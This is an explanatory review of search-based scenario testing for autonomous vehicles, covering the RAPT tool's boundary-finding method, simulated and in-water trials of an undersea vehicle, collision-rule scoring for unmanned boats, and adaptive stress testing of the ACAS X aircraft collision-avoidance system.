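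Experts usually write a separate short test for each vehicle behavior, which can miss what happens when goals compete. For example, a vehicle on a covert survey has to surface for a satellite position fix, but surfacing risks detection. RAPT searches in simulation for scenarios where such conflicts change the outcome, so that engineers can use their few live runs to test those.

### How the tool chooses scenarios

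A test engineer lists the parameters that may vary, such as obstacle positions or start time, and sets a range for each. The engineer also chooses the scores, which must depend only on what an observer outside the vehicle could measure, because the tool treats the vehicle's software as a black box. RAPT simulates a first batch of random scenarios and then repeats this loop:

1. It draws a large pool of candidate scenarios at random, without running them.
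2. It estimates how informative each candidate would be, based on the completed runs most similar to it.
3. It runs the candidates with the highest estimates and adds their results to the record.

The estimate for a candidate scenario X is

M(X) = σ(X)^g × d(X)^v

σ measures how much the scores of the nearest completed runs differ, and d is the average distance to those runs after the tool rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1. The exponents g and v set the balance between refining known boundaries and exploring. If the scores are categories, such as pass and fail, σ is the share of neighbor pairs with different outcomes. The invented figures below assume four neighbors and set both exponents to 1.

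| Candidate | Four nearest runs | σ | d | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 pass, 2 fail | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| B | 3 pass, 1 fail | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| C | 4 pass | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The tool would run B first because the space around it is emptier, even though its neighbors disagree a little less than A's. The formula gives candidate C an estimate of zero however far away its neighbors are, so the search could overlook a small pocket of failures in a region where all the early runs succeeded.

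*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the search that used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts the score of an untried scenario and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search favored scenarios where the predicted score changed steeply and the uncertainty was high. But its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so twice as many runs take eight times as long. The nearest-neighbor version needs much less computing time for large studies.

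After the simulations finish, RAPT sorts the runs into performance modes. With pass/fail scores, each combination of results is a mode. With continuous scores, such as distance from a target, a clustering algorithm groups similar results without a preset number of groups. The tool then finds each run's nearest neighbor in a different mode and keeps the closest matches as boundary pairs. RAPT needs only the scores that the simulation already records, whereas earlier searches of this kind mostly looked for collisions and needed a formula for how close each scenario came to one.

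### Checks against known boundaries

Mullins first tried the search on mathematical functions with known boundaries, because nobody knows where the true performance boundaries of a complicated vehicle lie. One of them, Plates2D, divides a square into regions with five labels and sharp edges between them. Plates3D does the same with a cube. He compared the search with a Sobol sequence, a space-filling design that spreads its samples evenly.

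Precision is the share of samples that land near a true boundary, and coverage is the share of the boundary that has a sample nearby. The last row for each function gives the number of samples needed to cover 90 percent of the boundary.

| Function | Measure | Space-filling | Nearest-neighbor search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates2D, 1,000 samples | Precision | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| | Coverage | 31.7% | 59.2% |
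| | Samples for 90% coverage | 1,100 | 500 |
| Plates3D, 3,000 samples | Precision | 3.5% | 12.2% |
| | Coverage | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| | Samples for 90% coverage | 26,200 | 12,100 |

The search was about three times as precise and needed fewer than half as many samples. The exact two-dimensional figures are doubtful, because the search cannot have covered 90 percent of the boundary after 500 samples but only 59 percent after 1,000. The dissertation also gives almost identical precision and coverage for a second two-dimensional function with a very different shape, which suggests a copying error. The search's advantage itself is more credible, because the earlier Gaussian-process version also covered nearly all of the Plates2D boundary with less than half the samples that a space-filling design needed.

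Mullins also tested LOLA-Voronoi, a published adaptive method, which did little better than the space-filling design. That method is designed to model a function accurately everywhere, so it places many samples far from the boundaries.

The advantage shrank when he added parameters that had no effect on the outcome. He added up to ten to Plates3D and ran each search for 10,000 samples. Precision fell by about 90 percent, and the search soon did no better than space-filling. Irrelevant parameters distort the distances between scenarios, so two scenarios can look far apart only because they differ in something that doesn't matter.

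To fix this, Mullins trained a classification tree, a model that predicts outcomes through a series of yes-or-no splits, on the completed runs. He used it to estimate how much each parameter mattered, then reduced the scale of the unimportant parameters. With this correction, precision fell by only about 15 percent. The corrected search also performed better on a function with eight inputs and four outputs, but its advantage shrank as it searched for the boundaries of more outputs at once.

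These tests are easier than a real mission because no output in them depends on more than three inputs, while a mission's success may depend on many more. The correction works by ignoring parameters, so it can't help much when most of them matter.

Randomness also weakened the search. Mullins blurred the boundaries of Plates2D so that a sample exactly on a boundary had an even chance of getting the wrong label, and that chance fell with distance. The search gradually lost precision as he widened the blur. Once the blurred zones overlapped across the whole square, the search spread its samples as evenly as the Sobol sequence did. Random errors across the square did more damage, because the search treats an isolated wrong result as a boundary and wastes samples around it. Precision and coverage dropped steeply as the error rate rose from 0 to 10 percent, though the search still beat the space-filling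 design.

### A million simulated missions

The main study used a simulated mission that engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington, helped to design. The mission also appears in a journal article, *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018). In an area three kilometers on a side, the vehicle must spend a set time in each of three survey areas, in order of priority, and surface in a transmission area during a certain time window. It must also avoid obstacles, stay out of a no-go area and return to a recovery point before its energy runs out. The vehicle starts with all the mission information except the locations of the obstacles, which it must detect with a sonar that reaches 100 meters.

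The study varied 18 parameters:

| Part of the mission | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Start time, between midnight and noon | 1 |
| Start and length of the transmission window | 2 |
| Position of the transmission area | 2 |
| Position of the no-go area | 2 |
| Positions of two barriers, each 700 meters long | 4 |
| Positions of three small obstacles | 6 |
| Priority order of the survey areas | 1 |

The start time matters because it determines the tidal current the vehicle meets. The simulated current peaks at 3 meters per second, the vehicle's top speed, so a vehicle heading straight into the peak current makes no progress.

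There were four performance modes. In a total success, the vehicle met every mission and safety requirement, and in a total failure, it missed at least one of each. In a mission success, it finished its tasks but broke a safety rule, and in a safety success, it stayed safe but left a task undone.

Mullins submitted one million runs chosen by a Sobol sequence and another million chosen by the search with the correction for unimportant parameters. About 850,000 of the Sobol runs and 883,000 of the search runs were valid. The rest had impossible settings, such as an obstacle on top of the recovery point, or otherwise produced no usable result.

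Safety success was the most common mode in both sets. The search sampled it less often and the two rarest modes, mission success and total success, more often. The share of samples on the most common boundary, between safety success and total failure, fell by 20 percent, while the share on each of the other boundaries rose by at least 50 percent. This would give an engineer many more examples of the rarer changes in behavior to study.

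The search also produced slightly tighter boundary pairs. For each type of boundary, the two scenarios in a pair were 4 to 8 percent closer together than in the space-filling set. In an evenly filled space with *n* parameters, the distance between neighboring runs is inversely proportional to the *n*th root of the number of runs, so even a small reduction in distance can take many more runs. If all 18 parameters mattered equally, a space-filling design would need roughly 2 to 4.5 times as many runs to match the search. If only six mattered, it would need 1.3 to 1.6 times as many. The true figure is probably between these estimates, because some of the parameters had little effect.

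A million runs cover 18 parameters thinly, since trying every combination of two values for each takes 262,144 runs, and three values take 387 million. The scenarios in a boundary pair can therefore differ considerably. Mullins equates a distance of 0.01 with moving the start time by 27 minutes, a barrier by 152 meters, or a small obstacle by 457 meters. One percent of a 12-hour range is only about 7 minutes, so the conversion presumably includes the correction for importance.

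No one knows the true boundaries of this mission, so Mullins could not calculate precision or coverage. The study shows that the search found more boundary examples and closer ones, but it cannot show whether either method missed a type of failure altogether.

A search of this size also needs a computing cluster and software that runs quickly. Some vehicle software runs only in real time, so Mullins trained neural networks to stand in for it by imitating a vehicle's decisions. The networks' performance boundaries closely matched those of the original software, but their predictions were less reliable near a boundary. Since the search takes most of its samples there, engineers would need to rerun the resulting pairs with the real software.

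### A vehicle stuck behind a barrier

One boundary pair from the study consists of a total success and a total failure. The two scenarios look almost the same on a map, and the vehicle takes the same route in both until it reaches one of the barriers. It gets around the barrier and completes the mission in one scenario, but in the other it does not get past it and fails both its mission and its safety requirements.

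The cause is the vehicle's steering method, called potential field navigation. The software treats the destination as a force pulling the vehicle forward and each obstacle as a force pushing it away, and the vehicle follows the sum. When a long barrier lies directly between the vehicle and its destination, the push and pull can cancel, leaving the vehicle in a local minimum, a spot where every small move seems worse than staying put. Slightly to one side, the forces no longer balance and the vehicle slides around the end of the barrier, so a small change in the angle of approach can decide whether the mission succeeds.

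The search found a pair of scenarios that shows where this fault, which engineers already knew about, takes effect in this mission. A developer could use the pair to check a repair, and a test planner might avoid the failing scenario on the water, where the vehicle could be lost.

Few test planners would predict the results of the other pair of scenarios that Mullins examines. In both, the vehicle fails to get past the barriers and heads for the transmission area instead. In one, the transmission window is shorter, so the vehicle gives up on the barriers sooner and saves enough fuel to finish its survey. On the way home, however, it gets stuck between the barriers and the no-go area. As its fuel runs down, its emergency rules send it straight through the no-go area to the recovery point, which breaks a safety rule. In the other scenario, which has the longer window, the vehicle obeys the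 safety rules but doesn't finish the survey.

Mullins reached this explanation by elimination. The small obstacles and the no-go area were in quite different places in the two scenarios, but the vehicle that obeyed the safety rules had little contact with them. The start time and the survey priorities were almost the same. That left the transmission window, which the software's analysis also rated as important. The argument is plausible but indirect, because several parameters changed at once. Engineers could test it by rerunning one scenario with only the window changed, then varying the window and the barrier position together in a small designed experiment.

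### Navigation error and blurred boundaries

In the main study, the same scenario always produced the same result. Real vehicles are less predictable because they cannot receive satellite signals while submerged, so their estimates of their own position drift. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added this drift and random changes in the current to the simulation. They generated 40,000 scenarios by varying the start time and the positions of one obstacle and one no-go area, and ran each ten times.

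The vehicle could detect obstacles with sonar, but it had to rely on its estimated position to avoid the no-go areas and find the places it had to survey. Its software did not allow for errors in that estimate. Three runs of one scenario ended in a total success, a safety success and a mission success, although the vehicle tried to follow the same route each time. A drift of a few meters could take it across the edge of the no-go area or past its target.

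Drift in the vehicle's position estimate turned the sharp boundaries between passing and failing scenarios into wide zones where a scenario might do either. The researchers raised the drift rate from zero to 1 meter per second, at which ten minutes of steady drift would put the estimate 600 meters off. As the rate rose, the zones spread until they filled the entire test space. The researchers then trained a classification tree to predict which side of a boundary a scenario was on. Its errors increased with the drift until it did no better than chance, so the boundaries no longer gave any information about whether a scenario would pass.

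The same boundaries stayed sharp when the researchers used continuous measures: the vehicle's distance from its waypoint and its distance from the recovery point. The classification tree made about as many errors at high drift as with no drift. A one-meter difference can change a pass/fail score, but a distance changes sharply only when the vehicle behaves quite differently, for example by turning back early.

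Mullins describes one of the same 40,000 scenarios in which the vehicle returned home safely about half the time and hit an obstacle on the way back the other half. Small errors in its position estimate changed its calculation of whether it had enough fuel to continue. The scenario started near the peak of the tide, between 2 and 3 a.m., when the vehicle often turned back before reaching the survey area. Its closest distance to that area varied much more than in most other scenarios, but its pass/fail result for the mission varied less than in many scenarios where the vehicle's decisions never changed. A search guided by pass/fail results would have concentrated on those scenarios and might have missed the decision to turn back.

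A mission has dozens of continuous measures, and a search that uses them all spreads its runs too thinly. Mullins and his colleagues arranged the scores in a tree, with mission success and safety success at the top, scores for individual tasks and obstacles below them, and distances and times at the bottom. The software groups the runs by the top scores, then splits each group by the scores at each lower level in turn. It can merge the resulting small groups to recover the boundaries for any measure. With 66 measures and about 863,000 runs, this took about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the earlier method.

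The tree helps engineers find changes in behavior that the top scores hide, but only among the runs the search has made. A search guided by the top scores makes few runs near the boundaries of the other measures, so the pairs found there are far apart. Mullins recommends searching with the top scores first, using the tree to choose which behaviors to study, and then running a second batch of simulations around them.

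The vehicle could fail its mission even when the continuous measures showed sharp boundaries. At the highest drift rate it consistently missed its target and could not complete the mission, yet the boundaries were nearly the same as with no drift. The vehicle was making consistent decisions based on a wrong estimate of its position. Engineers need the continuous measures to study those decisions and repeated pass/fail results to learn how often the mission succeeds.

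### Software designed to fail

The main weakness of this evidence is that the laboratory deliberately gave the simulated vehicle poor decision-making software. In the main study, it did this to spread the runs more evenly among the four performance modes, so that the researchers could see whether the search detected the boundaries between them. In the 2017 study, which used a simpler vehicle with three obstacles, Mullins and colleagues wrote that they had given the vehicle "naive autonomy" to create boundaries for the search to find.

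That is a reasonable way to test a search method, because if a search finds no failures in excellent software, the search may be poor or there may have been nothing to find. But it means the failures are not evidence about the quality of any vehicle the Navy uses. The laboratory also wrote the search tool, the simulator and the vehicle's software, so the study did not test whether the tool works as well on software from another developer.

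The results also don't show that the search would keep its advantage with better software, in which failures should be rarer. Suppose one scenario in 100,000 leads to a certain kind of failure. A first batch of 10,000 random runs would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. If it included none, the search would concentrate its later batches around the boundaries it had already found. A million evenly spread runs would include about ten such failures. Engineers testing a mature vehicle should therefore reserve some of their simulations for space-filling runs, as the laboratory did with a fifth of the simulations for its November 2017 trial in the water.

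## Did the predicted failures appear when the undersea vehicle was in the water?

From 14 to 17 November 2017, the laboratory's team ran five boundary pairs from the simulator on a real vehicle at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's range in Keyport, Washington. Mullins reports in his dissertation that all five predicted differences in behavior appeared in the water. However, the team first had to alter the scenarios by hand for two of the pairs, and in a third pair the vehicle left the predicted route partway through the mission.

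### Preparing the mission

The vehicle was an Iver2, a commercial craft about five feet long, six inches across and 60 pounds. It ran the laboratory's own decision-making software, which stood in for that of a vehicle a range would normally test. Beforehand, the team measured the Iver2's drag, buoyancy, speed and battery use in the Chesapeake Bay and added the results to the simulator, along with a realistic drift in the vehicle's estimate of its position. They also made new tide files from the averaged records of oceanographic stations near Keyport.

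The mission was a reduced version of the one in the million-run study, with the same surveys, transmission and recovery. It also had two waypoints that were recommended but not required. The team dropped the three small obstacles because they rarely changed the vehicle's behavior, which removed six of the 18 parameters. It then added the starting battery charge, for a total of 13.

The team also moved everything closer together so that each run took less than 30 minutes. The exact layout is uncertain, because Mullins still lists an operating area three kilometers on a side and a transmission window that opens at least 30 minutes after the start. Both figures match the earlier, longer mission, so he may have carried them over by mistake.

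More importantly, the engineers replaced the long barriers with no-go areas, because they had no practical way to put the barriers in the water and the Iver2 had no sonar that could have detected them. They modified the software to treat these areas as obstacles, which it "detected" with a simulated sonar. If the vehicle entered a no-go area, this counted as a collision and a safety failure, but the vehicle kept going.

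### Choosing five pairs

The team generated 150,000 scenarios for the new mission, and about 123,000 of them produced usable results. The rest had impossible settings or failed to run on the computing cluster. The vehicle completed its mission objectives in 93 percent of the usable runs and broke a safety rule in 57 percent, so it did both in at least half of them. A search chose most of the scenarios, so the 57 percent is not an estimate of the vehicle's overall failure rate.

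The mission was easy to complete because the smaller area left less time for the tide and the barriers to cause problems. A vehicle that started with more than 16 percent of its battery charge almost always finished, unless the transmission window closed before it arrived. Most violations happened near the waypoints or on the paths between them, where the shortest route differed from the safe one.

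In most of the boundary pairs, the vehicle made the same decisions in both scenarios, but a small deviation took it across the edge of a no-go area in one of them. The team therefore used the tree of detailed scores to look for pairs in which the vehicle made different decisions.

The schedule allowed only 24 runs in the water. The team selected five pairs, or ten scenarios, and planned to run each scenario twice, leaving four runs in reserve. It favored behaviors that mattered most to performance and that it expected to reproduce in the field. Most of the pairs it left out were variations on the same behaviors, but some resulted from software faults that occurred unpredictably. Mullins considered these faults important, but studying them would have taken more time in the water than the team had. The trial therefore did not test whether the simulator predicts such faults correctly.

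### Extra simulations around each scenario

Before going to Keyport, the team needed to know what would happen if the real conditions differed slightly from the simulated ones. The main search had placed few runs near the selected changes in behavior, so the team simulated 2,000 variations of each selected scenario, making small random changes to its parameters.

The variations showed that most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated. The table gives the distances in the tool's rescaled units. The last column has one figure for each scenario in the pair.

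| Pair | Difference between the two scenarios | Distance in the main search | Distance after extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area near the first waypoint | 0.259 | 0.101, 0.256 |
| 2 | Whether it abandons the second waypoint or enters the no-go area beside it | 0.340 | 0.050, 0.042 |
| 3 | Whether it finishes the surveys or leaves early to transmit | 0.247 | 0.050, 0.042 |
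| 4 | Whether it resumes the survey after transmitting or goes home | 0.253 | 0.052, 0.073 |
| 5 | Whether it can finish on its battery by transmitting before it surveys | 0.295 | 0.054, 0.073 |

Some of these figures may be copying errors. Pairs 2 and 3 have identical distances after the extra runs, and the original table lists pair 4 with the scenario numbers of pair 3. The general finding is more reliable than any single figure because the simulated routes that Mullins describes also show new behaviors close to the selected scenarios.

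For pairs 1 and 5, the extra runs found the expected boundary, but closer. For pair 2, they found a second boundary that depended on the battery. After transmitting, the vehicle would return to surveying if it had enough charge and go home otherwise. This decision did not depend on the waypoint, so the team kept the pair and accepted that the later part of the route might differ from the prediction.

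Pairs 3 and 4 were riskier because small changes in the scenario could produce different behavior. In pair 3, a very small change in the length of the transmission window changed the number of surveys completed from one to three. If the real vehicle ran slightly faster or slower than the simulated one, both scenarios in a pair could produce the same behavior. The team prepared spare versions with the two scenarios farther apart, changing the window length for pair 3 and the battery charge for pair 4. It planned to run the original scenarios first and use the spares if the vehicle did not behave as predicted.

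### Results for each pair

In pair 1, a navigation fault made the simulated vehicle enter a no-go area when the area was too close to the first waypoint. The vehicle neither steered around the area nor gave up on the waypoint. The real vehicle did the same and followed the simulated routes closely. This was the simplest prediction because it depended mainly on where things were and much less on timing or battery charge.

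Pair 2 involved a no-go area beside the second waypoint. When the area was very close, the simulated vehicle abandoned the waypoint and stayed safe. When the area was slightly farther away, the vehicle tried to reach the waypoint and entered the area. A person writing tests by hand might not expect the extra room to lead to a worse result. The real vehicle did the same in both cases, with no changes to the scenarios. However, it completed the mission faster and with more charge than predicted, so the rest of its route differed from the simulation, as the extra runs had indicated it might.

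Pair 3 tested how the transmission window affected the surveys. In the simulation, the vehicle had time to finish the surveys in one scenario but left early in the other to transmit before the window closed. In the water, it left early in both. The engineers then lengthened the window in the first scenario and shortened it in the second, and Mullins reports that these changes confirmed the boundary.

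The scenarios in pair 4 differed mainly in a small amount of starting charge, which determined whether the vehicle went back to finish its last survey after transmitting. In the water, both original scenarios again fell on the same side of the boundary. The vehicle presumably had enough charge to resume the survey both times, since the team fixed this by reducing the charge in one scenario. With less charge, the vehicle went home without finishing, as the simulation had predicted for that side, but it turned back earlier than expected. Mullins concedes that the team had underestimated how sensitive this decision was to the charge and the time of transmission.

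Pair 5 compared two ways of using the battery. In one scenario, the vehicle saved energy by transmitting before it surveyed, and it completed the mission. In the other, it needed to cross the operating area twice and did not have enough charge. The real vehicle matched both predictions, but the team could run the pair only once because of unsafe weather.

Mullins does not report how many of the 24 runs the team completed. He presents the results as maps of overlapping tracks from repeated runs and does not measure how far the tracks were from the simulated routes. Readers can see that the routes have similar shapes but cannot calculate how often the vehicle behaved as predicted.

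### Wrong tides and an unexplained speed

Mullins attributes the shifts in the results to two errors. The first was in the tide files, which had almost no relationship to the currents the vehicle met. He writes in one place that the team created these files and in another that somebody provided them, so the source of the error is unclear. The averaging may have contributed, because tidal currents vary in strength and timing from day to day.

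The second error concerned the vehicle's speed, but the dissertation contradicts itself about it. At the start of the results, Mullins writes that the Iver2 ran faster than the simulated vehicle. In his account of pair 3 and in his closing discussion, he writes that it ran slower. He gives no measured speeds that could show which is correct.

Each version explains some of the results. A faster vehicle would finish sooner with more charge left, which fits pairs 2 and 4. A slower one would have to leave its surveys earlier to reach the transmission area in time, which fits pair 3. Both could be true if the current helped the vehicle on some runs and slowed it on others, but the published results include no test of this.

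Mullins describes the errors as a bias that moved all the performance boundaries in a similar way, as if the transmission windows opened later and the battery held more charge. If so, engineers could estimate the shift from the first few runs and correct the remaining predictions, and he recommends developing software to do this. But in pair 3 the Iver2 left its surveys early, which a vehicle with more time before its window would not need to do. If different scenarios shifted in different directions, a single correction would improve some predictions and worsen others.

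### Did the trial validate the simulation?

Three of the five boundaries appeared with the original scenarios, but the whole route matched in only two pairs. For the other two boundaries, the simulator put at least one scenario on the wrong side. Mullins concludes that the trial validated the simulation because the vehicle showed all the targeted behaviors, but these results support a narrower conclusion.

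The altered scenarios showed that those two boundaries existed, which there was little reason to doubt. If software sends a vehicle home when the battery is low, the vehicle's behavior must change at some level of charge, and the useful prediction is where that level lies. Mullins doesn't say how much charge the engineers removed in pair 4 or how much they changed the window in pair 3, so the size of the simulator's error is unknown. It is also unclear whether the team reduced the charge in pair 3, because Mullins says so in his summary but mentions only the window in his account of that pair.

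He also claims that every behavior that occurred had been predicted by either the main search or the extra simulations. This is a weak test for pair 3 because the 2,000 variations included vehicles that completed one, two or three surveys, so almost any result would have matched one of them.

The extra simulations were more successful as a warning. Before the trial, they identified pairs 3 and 4 as fragile, and those were the two that at first failed to show a difference. They also showed that the route in pair 2 might change after the transmission, which it did. The team prepared its altered scenarios before seeing the results. This is some evidence for Mullins's argument that a prediction is more certain when the scenario is farther from a boundary. Pair 5 is an exception, because its scenarios were also close to a boundary and still matched the predictions, but the team ran it only once.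 A proper test would have included several scenarios far from any boundary, to check that the vehicle behaved as predicted every time.

The trial could validate only some parts of the simulator. The laboratory's software made the decisions both in the simulation and on the vehicle, and a simulated sonar supplied the obstacle data, so the trial differed from the simulation mainly in the vehicle's movement, its navigation errors, the current and the battery. The results do not show whether a vehicle with a real sonar would detect a barrier in time, mistake a school of fish for one, or avoid something solid.

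Mullins also claims, from his own review of the literature, that this was the first study to turn the results of search-based testing into field tests, and that all earlier work had stayed in simulation. People chose the ten scenarios and altered some of them, so the process was not fully automatic. The trial also did not compare the search with the usual method, in which experts write the tests. That comparison would require range engineers to write a second set of scenarios, the same number of runs for each set, and a count of the faults each set revealed.

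### Use of the tool after 2017

Mullins reports that the laboratory installed the software at Keyport and that the range would use it to design more tests. In his dissertation abstract, he goes further and describes the tool as one "used at naval testing facilities," but he gives no results from any field trial other than the one in November 2017. In their 2017 article, Mullins and colleagues name Johan Stewart as the engineer who led the installation at Keyport, which confirms that the range received the tool but not that its staff later used it on a Navy vehicle. In their 2019 article, they returned to the simulated vehicle and did not report the runs in the water.

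The tool was still in development several years later. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), a trade magazine, reported that engineers had used it to test whether unmanned surface vessels follow the rules for avoiding collisions. The magazine also reported that the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy had paid for a new graphical interface, which helps engineers see where a software change has improved a vehicle's performance and where it has not. The article does not name the vessels or the test range, and it gives no results.

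## What have scenario searches found in ships, aircraft and ground robots?

The Johns Hopkins laboratory designed RAPT for aircraft and ground vehicles as well as vessels, but the 2017 article by Mullins and colleagues demonstrates it only on mathematical functions and a simulated undersea vehicle. Researchers at the laboratory have also worked on scenario searches to test an unmanned boat, a collision-avoidance system for airliners and a bomb-disposal robot. Almost all of this work took place in simulation.

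### Unmanned boats and the collision rules

Ships avoid each other by following international regulations known as COLREGS. When two vessels' paths cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the other should hold its course and speed. Other rules cover vessels that meet head-on or overtake. The drafters deliberately left parts of the rules vague and relied on the judgment of experienced mariners, so it is hard to write software that follows the rules and to check whether it did.

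*Improving Evaluation Methodology for Autonomous Surface Vessel COLREGS Compliance* describes a search for COLREGS violations by one candidate boat. The method works much like RAPT and groups the failures by type. The scenarios varied many parameters and gave the boat competing priorities. The study concludes that conventional tests do not cover the full range of such software's behavior. It examined only one boat's software, but its conclusion agrees with what the same approach showed in undersea vehicles.

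Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, applied this kind of search to a route planner he had designed for a boat, with support from the laboratory. He scored each simulated run on how well the boat did its mission, stayed safe and followed the rules. The search found "several types of unexpected failures." The undersea studies tested deliberately weak software, but Stankiewicz meant his planner to work well, so these failures are better evidence that a search can help a developer.

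Stankiewicz also used the searches to compare versions of the software. A software fix can make a boat perform better in some encounters and worse in others, which an average score may hide. Two searches seldom run the same scenarios, so engineers cannot compare their scores directly. Stankiewicz trained a model on each version's results to predict how that version would have scored in the other's scenarios. He then grouped the scenarios where performance had dropped, according to the size of the drop and the conditions that produced it.

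Stankiewicz tested the planner on the water with a 29-foot boat in six scenarios. Three involved one other vessel, in a crossing, a nearly head-on approach and an overtaking maneuver. The other three involved several vessels, and in two the rules required the boat to do conflicting things. His abstract presents these runs as evidence that the planning method works on a real boat, not as a check on the failures the search had found in simulation.

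#### Scoring an encounter when the rules conflict

A scenario search needs a way to score each test, but the collision rules may not provide one when several vessels meet. If three ships approach the same point from directions 120 degrees apart, each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left, and it cannot do both. A tester who scored each pair of ships separately would mark down every possible maneuver.

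Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov, in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, proposed scoring the risk instead. They draw an ellipse around each vessel to mark the water that should stay clear, with more room ahead and to starboard. The ellipse grows with the vessel's length and speed. The scale factor *f* is 1 when another vessel is on the edge of the ellipse and gets smaller as it moves inward. The risk is

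r = 1 / (1 + e^(10(f − 0.5)))

This gives a risk of 0.007 at the edge, 0.5 when *f* is one-half and 0.92 when *f* is one-quarter. Each vessel has its own ellipse, so the method combines the two risks. If both are 0.5, the combined risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The method then projects both courses forward and takes the highest combined risk. It multiplies this by a similar index for a larger ellipse, which marks the distance at which a mariner should start to maneuver.

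The final score for an encounter depends on how high the risk rose and how long it stayed high:

S = J_M × [1 + 0.75 (2J_C − 1)(1 − J_M)]

J_M is 1 minus the highest risk, and J_C is 1 minus the ratio of the average risk to the highest risk. In a simulation of the three-ship encounter at 20 knots, an ideal set of maneuvers scored 0.99. A standard planner with the collision rules added scored 0.78 in that encounter and averaged 0.69 over 100 randomized scenarios. The planner's J_M was 0.62 in the three-ship encounter and averaged 0.52 over the randomized scenarios, so its highest risk averaged 0.48 there.

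These 100 scenarios were a test of the score, not a search. The score also depends on settings that have no agreed values. Stankiewicz and colleagues tuned the numbers in both formulas and arbitrarily set the size of the larger ellipse based on the size of the vessels. They acknowledge that most encounters between several vessels have no "correct" maneuver to compare with, so the score is better for ranking planners than for passing or failing one. If a search used the score to find performance boundaries, changing the settings could move some of them, so testers would need to check which failures remained under other reasonable settings.

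### Likely near-collisions between aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The United States has required it on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats since 1991. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X. According to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022), ACAS X has separate versions for commercial aviation (ACAS Xa), large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) and small unmanned aircraft (ACAS sXu), with another in development for helicopters and air taxis.

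Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for weaknesses in prototypes of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. The FAA and NASA funded this civil study, which simulated pilots following the system's instructions. It did not test the versions for unmanned aircraft.

#### How the search earns its reward

RAPT looks for performance boundaries, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers learn more from plausible failures, since almost any system can fail in a hostile enough environment. For example, no collision-avoidance software can save a car if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment.

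Each simulated encounter begins with two or three aircraft that could come too close together. The simulator advances one second at a time, and the search controls the random part of the pilots' flying, including changes in speed, climb and turn. A statistical model based on radar records of American air traffic gives the likelihood of each action. A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

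The search uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries many sequences of actions and favors those that earn a higher total reward. The total for one encounter is

G = Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + (R if a near-collision occurs, −d if not)

Here *p* is the likelihood of the pilots' actions *x* at time *t*, given the situation *s*. *R* is a fixed bonus for a near-collision, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance guides the algorithm toward near-collisions. A 300-foot miss gets a higher reward than an equally likely 800-foot miss, although neither is a near-collision. Near-collisions all get the same bonus, so their rewards differ only by likelihood.

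Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two near-collisions each require three unusual actions by a pilot. In one, the actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.01. In the other, each action has a probability of 0.3, and the product is 0.027. The logarithms add up to −4.6 and −3.6, so the algorithm ranks the second encounter higher, which contains no single action as rare as 0.1.

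The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It records the sequences it has tried as a branching tree and spends most of its runs on branches that have done well, but it also tries some that it has explored less. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see or reset, so they had the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Because the same seeds always produce the same encounter, the algorithm can return to a promising moment by replaying the earlier seeds and then try a different continuation.

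#### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues ran four searches. In the table, a start is one set of initial positions, speeds and headings.

| Near-collisions sought | Starts | Simulations per start | Starts with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| With ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
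| With TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The 18 percent in the first row is the share of starts from which the search found a near-collision. As in other searches, it is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million randomly generated encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had about 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000. The search may also have missed near-collisions from the other 82 starts, so they were not necessarily safe.

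Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react to an instruction. A pilot who was above the other aircraft when told to climb was then below it, and climbed toward it. Fast turns and steep climbs or descents made this worse by leaving less time to respond. In other cases, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, or suddenly climbed or dived toward an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

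Lee and colleagues consider these maneuvers very rare in real flying. The simulation probably made the sudden ones too common because it left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. ACAS X could prevent such cases by intervening sooner, but it would then give more unnecessary warnings.

The search with three aircraft exposed a fault in the system's logic. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages so that they don't both maneuver in the same direction. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the system told them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and teams working on both systems were addressing it. As with the undersea vehicle stuck behind a barrier, the search rediscovered a known fault, which is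 evidence that it can find real faults.

#### Comparing two systems

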